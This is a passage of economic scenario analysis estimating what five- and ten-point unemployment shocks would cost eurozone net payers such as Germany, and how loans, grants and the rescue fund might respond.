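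In the concentrated 5-point shock, Germany's share of the €45 billion would be around €14 billion a year, or 0.3% of its GDP, which it could afford. But the net payers would agree only if they believed that refusing would cost them more than €45 billion a year, and this would be hard to show outside a bond market panic. Lending the money at an expected loss of 10% would cost them €4.5 billion. They would almost certainly lend first, with conditions, and decide some years later whether to ease the terms. Meanwhile, Italians would be moving north to look for work, and governments there might tighten their rules on benefits.

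A ten-point rise in unemployment would strain every arrangement. If the shock were even, EU unemployment would pass 16%, and investors might doubt the guarantors as well as the borrowers. If it were concentrated, unemployment would reach about 30% in Spain and 26% in Italy, and the three countries would need about €200 billion a year. The eurozone's rescue fund and the proposed crisis mechanism could together lend them that much for a little over four years, as long as private investors kept refinancing their older debts. By then the three would owe another 20% of their GDP. They might be so unlikely to repay that new loans no longer made sense for the lenders, and a grant of that size would need unanimous consent. A country would be most likely to default or be forced out of the euro in this scenario.

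The losses could also be concentrated in Germany. A 10-point rise there alone would cost the German state about €110 billion a year, or 2.6% of GDP. Germany has much less debt than France or Italy, so it could borrow that much by itself for a long time and would not need the EU's loans. But it would also have less reason to guarantee loans to other countries. France, Italy and Spain would then have to guarantee more of any common borrowing, and investors already charge all three higher interest than they charge Germany.
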